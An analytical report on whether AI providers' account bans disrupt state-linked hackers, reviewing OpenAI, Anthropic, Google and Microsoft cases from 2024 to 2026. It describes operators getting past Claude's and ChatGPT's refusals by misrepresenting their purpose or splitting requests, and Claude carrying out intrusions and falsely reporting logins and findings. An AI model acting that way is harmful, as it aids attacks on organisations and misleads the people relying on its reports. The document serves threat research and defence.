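A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report also had several accounts, and kept returning to the same pieces of malware across conversations. ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, so he asked for harmless-looking components that he could assemble himself. Someone who works like this loses very little in a ban, because he can paste his latest version into a new account and continue without the half-day of rebuilding assumed in the earlier calculation.

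Other users were already looking at models that OpenAI doesn't control. The users behind one cluster of accounts wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. The cluster overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity track. The users also researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to automate more of their work, possibly including mass phishing. OpenAI banned them but could not tell whether they later used DeepSeek this way.

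In February 2025, OpenAI banned a Chinese surveillance project whose operators had used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The code mostly called a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If the tool was already running, the operators would have lost ChatGPT's help with programming but could have kept using the tool.

The best evidence of what happens after a ban comes from influence operations, because outsiders can see when their posts stop. In early June 2024, OpenAI cut off an operation it called A2Z, which used AI to run about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan. The accounts OpenAI had identified posted nothing during the European, British and French elections that summer. Some started posting again in late August, and a few of the new posts seemed to come from an AI model that wasn't OpenAI's. The following year,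 OpenAI linked the people behind A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had found and disrupted.

The ban silenced A2Z's known accounts for more than two months, after which at least some of the operators seem to have moved to another model. OpenAI thinks A2Z was unusually vulnerable because it used AI at almost every stage, from inventing people to drafting their replies. Most hackers at the time used AI for much less, so a ban would probably have interrupted them more briefly. Other influence operators came back to the same provider. A Philippine marketing company that OpenAI banned in 2025 apparently tried several times to return.

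### Why closing the accounts seemed enough

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds. In its latest hacking cases, it still found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. If that was right, hackers could do little extra harm with the models, so a provider didn't need to keep them out for long. It could close their accounts, share what it had learned and do the same again when they returned. It also wouldn't matter much if they switched to a rival's model for help with a script.

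But if the model was worth little to the hackers, losing it was also a weak penalty. A small obstacle might persuade a hacker not to bother opening another account, as may have happened with Contagious Interview, but he could go back to a search engine and a dictionary and keep hacking.

The judgement also depended on what counted as help. OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, which is a demanding test. The users who wrote to Taiwanese companies and American academics were seeking what OpenAI called "incremental efficiency". Efficiency matters in phishing because someone who can write twice as many convincing emails may find more victims without any new technique. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) looks at how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. By that standard, some help that looked negligible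 in 2024 might have counted for more.

Even a quick ban could come too late, because closing an account does not recall malware that is already in circulation. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code.

In another case in the same report, the model did more than assist. A criminal with no stated ties to a government used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool, to scan thousands of VPN systems for weaknesses, steal passwords during live break-ins and sort the stolen data. He may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, and some of his ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned his accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

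In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) revised its January assessment because it had seen attackers in real operations use malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. By then Anthropic had also found GTG-1002, a state-linked espionage campaign that used Claude as an agent. It was no longer safe to assume that a banned hacker who came back could do little harm.

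## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group of hackers was using Claude Code to break into networks in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

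Unlike the groups banned in 2024, GTG-1002 had Claude do most of the hacking, so it stood to lose much more from a ban. But Claude worked so quickly that a ban had to come within hours to protect some of the victims.

### What Claude did and what the operators did

The operators built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, most of them free to download. The framework assigned tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked their progress and combined the results. Claude's training should have made it refuse this work, but the operators misrepresented their purpose. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

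| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost none | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once, finding hundreds of services | Almost none |
| 3. Breaking in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved their use |
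| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up the stolen logins, the data and the methods used | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

The operators spent little time on approvals. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates in its blog post on the case that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

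Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which slowed them down. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved since, so they may hold attackers back less now.

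### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the technical steps of the attacks. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's blog post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected a day later. Nobody can type that fast, so the group had clearly automated the work. But speed isn't a measure of difficulty, since even a simple program that tries one password on 500 machines is faster than a person.

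Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%, while in the two examples above the operator accounts for about 1% to 14% of the combined time. The estimate therefore doesn't seem to be a share of working time, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighs an hour-long scan against a five-minute decision.

Anthropic can also see only what happens on Claude. Its records would include little of any time operators spent testing logins that Claude had invented, or of their work building the framework if they did that elsewhere. People's share of the work would probably be larger in a full count.

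Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. His written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He also said that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

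This is a better guide to what the group lost when Anthropic banned it. Without any model, the group would have needed about ten more hackers to keep up the same pace. A large intelligence service could probably find them if it thought the targets were worth it. A small contractor would struggle to, and might have to give up some targets.

### From detection to publication

Anthropic has given only approximate dates for most of its response. The last column of this timeline shows what closing accounts could still achieve at each point.

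| Date | Event | What a ban could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two weeks before detection | First attack activity that Anthropic has confirmed | Nearly the whole campaign, but Anthropic had not noticed it |
| Mid-September 2025 | Automatic detection leads to a human investigation | Unfinished break-ins, and further use of Claude inside networks already breached |
| The following ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it identifies them, warns victims and works with the authorities | Work through whichever accounts remain open |
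| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes the case | A return to Claude through new accounts |

According to Graham, Anthropic uses several detection systems, including classifiers and rules that match known patterns, and one of them led to an immediate human investigation. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked him why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham said the group had worked hard to get around the safeguards and had hidden where its traffic came from. Its operations also ran through many accounts.

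Two weeks is quick compared with the nine months for which hackers used Claude against Vietnam, but agentic hacking leaves much less time to intervene. In Anthropic's examples, finding a way into a network and extracting data from a database took Claude three to ten hours, plus up to half an hour of human review. Collecting and testing logins would have taken longer, but a group working at that speed could still break in and steal data within a day or two. A ban on the third day would come too late to prevent that theft.

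Anthropic closed each account as it found it instead of waiting until it had found them all. This probably warned the operators, who could then have rushed to save data or pass on their access. But if Anthropic had waited ten days, Claude could have gone on attacking some 30 organisations. Because the break-ins were so fast, closing each account immediately seems the better choice, even if it makes the remaining accounts harder to find.

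The ban could do most to stop the break-ins that were still under way. Claude was working on several targets at once, and closing an account stopped whatever it was doing through that account. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic has not said how many of those the ban interrupted and how many had already failed for other reasons, which may have included good security at some of the targets.

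A ban could do less for organisations that GTG-1002 had already breached. In the database example, Claude created a backdoor account, which would let the hackers return without repeating the break-in. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Those teams could log in to the victim's network without using Claude. Only the victim could shut them out, so for these organisations Anthropic's warning mattered more than the ban. Anthropic hasn't said when the group handed over access or whether the victims removed the intruders.

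The group also kept its framework, its tools and the records that Claude had written. Those records let operators take over from one another and resume a campaign after an interruption. A group with such records might need less than the half-day assumed in the earlier calculation to restart on a new account or with another company's model.

It is hard to say how long the ban kept GTG-1002 off Claude. The confirmed attacks lasted at most about 24 days, counting the two weeks before detection and the ten days Anthropic spent closing accounts. If each of a group's accounts lasted 24 days and took ten days to replace, the group would still have access 71% of the time. Outsiders cannot estimate the real figure because Anthropic has not published how long the accounts lasted or whether the operators tried to open new ones.

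### What the critics doubted

Anthropic published its account about seven weeks after the ten-day investigation, and security researchers immediately questioned it. Some called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), while others thought the company was overstating what had happened.

One complaint was that Anthropic hadn't published any indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Without these, an organisation that Anthropic hadn't warned had no way to check whether the same attackers had hit it too. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the omission with an advisory on Chinese espionage from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

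BleepingComputer reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, also criticised the "complete lack of IoCs" (indicators of compromise). However, he thought the operational impact should be close to zero, because existing defences would probably detect the free tools the hackers used. If he is right, the missing indicators harmed Anthropic's credibility more than they harmed defenders.

Graham told Congress that Anthropic had collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI companies. Sharing them could help another provider recognise GTG-1002 if the group tried to move there. It did not help organisations that weren't partners, or researchers who wanted to check Anthropic's claims. The Debrief's *Anthropic's First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front* suggests that details were held back because logs and victims' names could help imitators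 and complicate police work. That might justify withholding the logs, but governments regularly publish attackers' addresses without naming the victims.

Some researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). One of them, Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute agreed that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, but said that "human orchestration still anchors key elements" (The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025).

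Anthropic's account largely agrees with Corera. It describes people choosing targets and approving each major step, and the company acknowledged in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. They differ mostly in emphasis. The phrase "without substantial human intervention" in Anthropic's blog post fairly describes the hours between approvals, but it is misleading if it suggests that someone without hacking skills could have run the campaign.

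CyberScoop also raised the possibility that the hackers wanted to show others what they could do. In that case, Anthropic's publicity would have helped them. But the group worked hard to hide its traffic, which makes more sense if it wanted to keep spying unnoticed.

The November report gave no grounds for blaming China. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, someone gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any proof, and Claude said it did not. Claude's answer is weak evidence by itself, but anyone can confirm it by reading the report.

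A month later, Graham gave some grounds, citing technical evidence from the network that the group used to hide its traffic and targets that matched China's known interests. He also said the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. The network evidence is potentially the strongest, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Many people in the same time zone keep similar working hours, and attackers can fake them. The holidays would narrow down the suspects further, but Graham didn't say which ones he meant, and the 24 days of confirmed attacks could include very few.

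Independent confirmation could have come from a victim, a government agency or another security company. SC Media noted that this often takes time, because victims must finish their own investigations and governments coordinate before they accuse anyone. No independent agency had confirmed that China was responsible when Fox Business covered the case in *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, is more cautious than Anthropic and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry relies almost entirely on Anthropic's account, so it isn't a second source.

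Critics could also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. The Debrief notes that the case presents the company as a responsible developer in debates about regulation, including possible rules for open-source models. Anthropic's report also recommends AI for cyber defence and says the company's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack. These are reasons to want outside evidence, but they don't show that the attack never happened. Anthropic also admitted that hackers had deceived its model and used it to break into companies and government agencies, an admission that doesn't obviously help the company sell Claude.

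### China's reply

On 14 November, the day after Anthropic published its report, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he wasn't familiar with it. According to The Star, he objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposes hacking. Fox Business reported that Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and said China cracks down on all cyberattacks in accordance with the law.

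China would probably have denied the accusation whatever evidence Anthropic had published. But a foreign official deciding whether to blame China could rely only on an American company's claim and a general description of its evidence. Withholding the details may have protected Anthropic's detection methods, but it also made China's denial easier to sustain.

Anthropic didn't name any individual, unit or contractor. If the operators worked for a company like i-Soon, that company could keep selling to the ministries with its reputation undamaged, and the campaign might even impress its customers.

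### What Congress heard

On 26 November, three Republican committee chairmen asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that they had invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Graham appeared for the company at the hearing on 17 December.

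Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government "against our country". In his written testimony, Graham described the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies" and didn't say that any victim was American. Whether any victims were American matters for deterrence because a government has more reason to retaliate when its own agencies or companies are attacked.

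Nobody at the hearing proposed charges or sanctions against the hackers. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, said the United States should be "disrupting and dismantling threat actors", but his specific proposals were to stop selling advanced chips to China and to extend a law that protects companies when they share information about attacks. Graham asked for government testing of new models, faster exchange of threat information, and better AI tools for defenders. These measures could deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed, but they would not punish GTG-1002.

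Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, compared the situation with the nuclear arms race. He said the United States and Russia eventually had enough weapons to destroy each other, but he saw no such limit with AI. Nye considers such comparisons misleading. Josh Brecheen, who chairs the other subcommittee, made a point more relevant to bans. He said that even if American companies put safeguards on their models, attackers "will find other ways to access this technology".

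Graham argued that the ban was possible because China lacked good alternatives to American models. In his view, American export controls had kept China short of the chips it needed to train equally good ones. Because the hackers "had to use our systems", he said, Anthropic could detect them, stop them and tell the government. He warned that if China gets more chips, its hackers could use equally capable Chinese models without American safeguards, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming".

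Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief at Twitter, made a similar point when Magaziner asked about the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He said that American companies control the safeguards on their own models and would lose that control as China reached the same capabilities.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. But the argument is sound, within limits. It also means that bans may gradually become less useful, because each one gives a group like GTG-1002 another reason to use a model that Anthropic can't monitor. Graham thought that many existing models could soon be capable of such an attack.

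The hackers could also have learned from the ban. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican congressman, asked whether they might be watching how Anthropic fixed the problem so they could attack someone else. Graham replied that sophisticated actors were clearly preparing "for the next time, for the next model". He didn't say whether that included GTG-1002, but he evidently didn't think exposing one campaign had discouraged such groups in general.

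Dale Strong, another Republican, asked how much of this kind of misuse the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with the details. Anthropic had contacted the authorities during its ten-day investigation, but the hearing did not establish what they did with the information.

### What became of GTG-1002

Nobody seems to have publicly reported what the group did next. As of August 2026, MITRE's entry covered only the September 2025 campaign and gave no other name for the group. The Malpedia catalogue lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report, and GTG-1002 isn't among them. Its absence is weak evidence that the group stopped using Claude, because the list may be incomplete. Anthropic's newer group numbers also mostly have five digits, so the same people could appear under a different number.

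The silence has several possible explanations. The group may have returned to Claude without Anthropic recognising it, moved to another model, or gone back to hacking with less help from AI. Its members may also have joined other teams, in which case GTG-1002 no longer exists as a group, though its members are still hacking. No American charges against them have become public. Other hackers adopted the same method in 2026, so the ban did not deter others from using it.

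## What the reports of 2026 show, and what they cannot

GTG-1002 was the first state-linked group that an AI provider reported using the provider's own model to carry out most of an intrusion. Ten months after publishing that case, Anthropic said this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from government services to people working alone. Its September 2026 report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the hacking cases in the report may involve a government. Google also described state-linked hackers in several reports that year.

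The companies explain in detail what these hackers did with AI. They say much less about how long it took to catch the hackers or what the hackers did afterwards, which makes it hard to judge what a ban achieved.

### A Russian operation with AI at every stage

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a group it links to Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count may include some that the group only planned to attack.

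The group's confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. The group also stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built, who supplied its parts and what the company had not yet announced. The North African authority that lost 300,000 identity records also lost registry data on more than half a million companies.

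The group used AI to research targets, set up phishing sites, send the emails and watch for people who fell for them. Claude also ran commands inside breached networks under the operators' direction, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing work, the operators intervened mainly to revise the written instructions Claude Code followed.

The automatic rebuilding of malware matters most for deterrence, because it could remove most of the burden that US Cyber Command hopes to impose on adversaries by publishing their malware. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "in theory", get around detections faster than defenders develop them, but it doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how often one worked.

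Anthropic hasn't said when the group began using Claude, when it noticed the group or when it cut the group off. It says it disrupted every operation in the report, but its account of this one, unlike that of the Changsha group, doesn't mention closing accounts.

### What Microsoft saw of the same campaign

On 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's report came out, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign by Storm-2945, which it considers a team within Midnight Blizzard. The hackers had tampered with guest Wi-Fi networks, mostly in hotels, so that some guests landed on pages that stole their logins or tricked them into installing malware. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and says Microsoft's report covers the same method.

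Microsoft mentions neither GTG-20006 nor Claude, but its account matches Anthropic's in ways that would be hard to explain by chance. Both describe malware whose name suggests a cloud synchronisation service, and malware that stopped a victim's computer from receiving security updates. Microsoft also noticed that the hackers were revising their main program rapidly. Another program contained comments on how to avoid particular Microsoft detections, and the style of the comments made Microsoft suspect that AI had helped write the code. These findings fit Anthropic's description of agents rebuilding malware after a detection.

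Microsoft's dates allow a rough estimate of how long Storm-2945 had access to Claude. Microsoft says the group had been running AI-assisted operations since February 2026 and attacking hotel networks since early May. If the group used Claude throughout, including for the hotel attacks, it had access for at least three months. Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the upper limit is about seven months. But the estimate could be badly wrong, because the AI that Microsoft detected in February may have been another company's model, and Anthropic may have learned about the hotel attacks after it had already cut the group off.

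The hotel attacks were still going on when Microsoft published its report. Without the date of Anthropic's ban, outsiders can't tell whether the campaign had continued after losing Claude or whether Anthropic had left the accounts open. It may have left them open to watch the group and help the investigation, since Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their support.

The two reports are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic for its help, and Anthropic supports its attribution by saying that it is consistent with public reporting, which may include Microsoft's report. A reader who treats the reports as two separate judgements could be counting some of the same evidence twice.

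Other researchers had noticed the attacks from the victims' side. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) relays their findings of attacks in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, reportedly since June. Microsoft dates the start a month earlier, so researchers studying the same attacks can miss the first weeks.

The reports may also differ on who is responsible. According to CPO Magazine, the security company ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to APT28, which belongs to the GRU. The American and British governments say Midnight Blizzard works for a different agency, the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft acknowledges that the methods resemble an earlier GRU operation, but attributes the campaign to Midnight Blizzard. Either attribution points to the Russian state, which may be enough for a diplomatic protest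 but not for a prosecutor to charge individual officers.

Microsoft's report is still a large improvement on the evidence for GTG-1002. It confirms from outside Anthropic that the hotel campaign took place, and it lists web addresses, servers and malware samples that other organisations can check against their own records. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude contributed, because Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but doesn't say which model or how it measured this. Only the companies that run the models can settle what Claude contributed.

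### The students in Changsha

Anthropic calls the work of GTG-10007, the Changsha group, an espionage operation. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including energy, finance and health care companies and government agencies in several regions. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

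The operators devoted much of their effort to finding unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. AI agents examined the software, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code on copies of the software in a lab. Parts of this research continued while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The operators confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the workflow's possible flaws were real.

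The group's tie to the Chinese state is unclear. Thirteen other agents regularly collected public material, such as American military websites and contract notices, and the group had the results summarised in the style of intelligence reports, which suggests they were meant for somebody in government. But Anthropic names no ministry or customer, and one of the operators was looking for a job at a private company. The group could have been a contractor's team, or it could have been gathering material in the hope of finding a buyer, as i-Soon's staff allegedly did.

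The break-ins don't show whether the operators worked for a state. Anthropic says they hacked by hand only victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The Southeast Asian records seem to contradict this, unless the group's automated workflows obtained them. CyberScoop describes the flaw-hunting as the work of two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students, not how many others there were or who they worked for.

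Anthropic's ban stopped the operators' search for new flaws, at least on the accounts it closed, but they kept any working exploits they had already collected, which stay useful until the manufacturers fix the flaws. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but its description of this case doesn't mention warning the manufacturers. A warning could have done more lasting damage to the group's work than the ban did.

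### The hackers who used Gemini

Google can see more than most providers because it runs Gemini, tracks hacking groups and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. It can therefore sometimes link a hacker's use of Gemini to a later attack. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group, which Google hasn't attributed, that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

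That edition covers the last quarter of 2025, and most of its state-linked cases resemble the older ones. APT42, which works for Iran, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that might get the target to reply. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, researched defence companies, their technical jobs and their salaries. The Chinese group Temp.HEX compiled information on people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign.

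Other Chinese groups used Gemini for more technical work. APT31 pretended to be a security researcher trying out a hacking tool, and had the model analyse ways to attack specific targets in the United States. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to correct code and do research for its break-ins. Gemini refused its requests for forbidden capabilities, but the group evidently still found it useful. Because UNC795 used the model routinely, losing its accounts would have disrupted its work more than a ban disrupted Salmon Typhoon's in 2024, when that group was still working out what a model was good for.

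Google Threat Intelligence Group says it disabled "the assets associated with this activity" in each of these cases. Assets can include accounts and cloud projects. Google gives no numbers or dates, so readers cannot tell how much it disabled or how quickly. It also says it used what it learned to improve its classifiers and to train Gemini to refuse such requests. These changes could hinder a group even after it opens new accounts.

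Google had disabled accounts linked to APT42's activity by November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but the group appeared again in Google's February 2026 report. It may have come back after the ban. However, the report covers October to December 2025, so some of the activity could have taken place before the ban.

Bans can sometimes disrupt malware already on a victim's computer. In September 2025, Google found a program called HONESTCUE that requests part of its code from Gemini while running. If Google disables the key it uses, the program can't get that code. Google hasn't linked HONESTCUE to any known group and thinks a single developer or a small team was still testing it. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* describes another such program, an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY, and reports that Google disabled assets linked to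 it. A careful intelligence service would probably avoid making its malware depend on a company that can disable it.

### The first pipeline without a human in the loop

By September 2026, hackers were trying to automate larger parts of an attack. SecurityBrief reports that one China-linked group wanted Gemini to help design a system that could examine a target's network and decide what to do next. Another was using several models to write code for a pipeline that would break into systems and continue working inside them. Google's report that month described only early efforts of this kind, such as partly automated scanning and exploitation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*.

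Two months later, Google said it had found attackers who had fully automated part of the process. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a framework called exploit_agent. When the makers of popular web software release a security update, the framework compares the old and new code, identifies the flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and launches it against sites. This works because many sites take days or weeks to install an update. Google found data stolen from victims on the same server as the framework.

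The framework automated finding and exploiting flaws, but not every stage of an intrusion, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. Google hasn't attributed it to a government. Comments in its settings were in Russian, which suggests that whoever wrote them knows the language but doesn't show who employs them. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, and had tools for removing other attackers' backdoors from hacked servers. Though far from proof, this looks more like the work of a criminal competing for easy targets than of an intelligence service.

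The September and November reports do not show that hackers achieved full automation between those months. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet. If he had secured it, the November report might have read much like the previous one. The framework may also have been running already when Google Threat Intelligence Group published the previous report on 8 September. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* says the November report covers the third quarter of 2026, which had three weeks left at that point.

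The state-linked cases in the November report are less dramatic. Google found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Suspected Chinese espionage groups, among others, were also trying out free agentic tools that security professionals use to test networks. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one such tool, ARTEX, saying attackers had been using it since at least August against government, defence, health care and other organisations.

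A suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used AI in a way that account bans can barely affect. According to Help Net Security, it lured employees of cryptocurrency companies with fake recruiters, whose photographs carried a hidden watermark showing that AI had generated them. Once inside a company, the hackers changed the settings stored with its code so that opening Claude Code would download a backdoor. A provider might find and close the account that made the photographs. But the backdoor was downloaded through the victim's own copy of Claude Code, so the hackers didn't need a Claude account that Anthropic could close.

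### How the companies choose their cases

OpenAI's 2026 reports gave more space to propaganda and fraud than to hacking. According to OpenAI's list of contents, the February report covered romance scams, influence campaigns and a case it labelled "virtual targeting". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) followed in June, and the October report dealt with the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns described earlier. These reports do not establish that state hackers had stopped using ChatGPT. Microsoft thanked OpenAI for helping with the Storm-2945 investigation, so OpenAI presumably had something to contribute, though neither company has said what.

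Anthropic says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, so they are a poor guide to what state hackers usually do. A GRU officer who asked Claude to translate a paper in 2026 would probably not appear in the report, because OpenAI described that kind of use two years earlier. Some of the apparent shift from simple questions to agentic attacks could therefore be due to the companies reporting simple questions less often.

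Even so, the shift is probably real, because Google and Microsoft saw signs of it in attacks on victims as well as in the use of their own models. But Anthropic's statement that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report applies only to the cases it selected. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for all the state-linked accounts a provider closed in a year.

The hackers who get caught may also differ from those who don't. Google says the new attack frameworks are fast but leave traces that make them easier to detect. The Russian-speaking operator left his server open. Someone who asks a few careful questions from a clean account gives investigators much less to find, so agentic attacks are probably over-represented among the known cases. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their safeguards.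 It may be right, but it could also have found none because misuse of those models was better hidden.

Every provider also stands to gain from the cases it publishes. Google launched a security product that uses Gemini alongside its November report, and its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said defenders would have to adopt AI agents or risk falling behind. In one section of its report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies, some of them direct competitors, of copying Claude's abilities without permission.

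OpenAI's June report describes two Chinese campaigns, one against American data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI links the second campaign to false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category on a scale of influence campaigns' impact. It published the cases because it thought they revealed China's intentions. That is a reasonable argument, but a campaign with so little impact might have attracted less attention if its subject had been different.

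The companies are more likely to have left out unflattering cases than to have invented any. Stopping an attack makes a provider look competent, while finding the same group back on its servers six months later does not. Even so, Anthropic disclosed the nine months of misuse against Vietnam, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had returned. But a company that never looked for returning users would have found none to disclose.

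Google's count of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available doesn't depend on which users a provider chooses to write about. NTN24 reports that the average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and then jumped to 22 in August. This is what one would expect if AI were helping attackers find flaws, as it helped the Changsha group. But a single month's jump doesn't establish a trend, and the figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI or worked for a government.

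### Estimating the users nobody caught

No provider knows how many state hackers it has missed, but the overlap between two separate lists of known hackers could give a rough estimate. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If few are, there must be many fish they haven't caught.

Suppose a provider finds 20 state-linked groups using its model. Investigators who study break-ins separately find 15 groups that used the same model, 5 of which are also on the provider's list. The provider has found a third of the investigators' groups. If it also found about a third of all the groups using its model, the total would be around 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5). The two lists together contain 30 different groups, so about 30 more would be on neither list.

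These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to obtain because investigators at a victim's network can often see that an attacker used AI but not which model. The calculation also assumes that the two lists are independent, but companies share tips, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2024, so the same groups tend to appear on both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method would still be better than assuming that the published cases are the only ones.

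Outside evidence can also confirm individual cases. OpenAI (2025) found that at least one of the Chinese-language phishing accounts it banned that year was registered with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. The shared address ties a ChatGPT account to real attacks more firmly than similar methods would. It doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped, or whether the phishing stopped after the ban.

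### What is known about each case

The table brings together the best-documented state-linked cases since 2024. Where it says "not published", outsiders have no reliable information.

| Case and provider | Time to detection | Harm before the ban | Known later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
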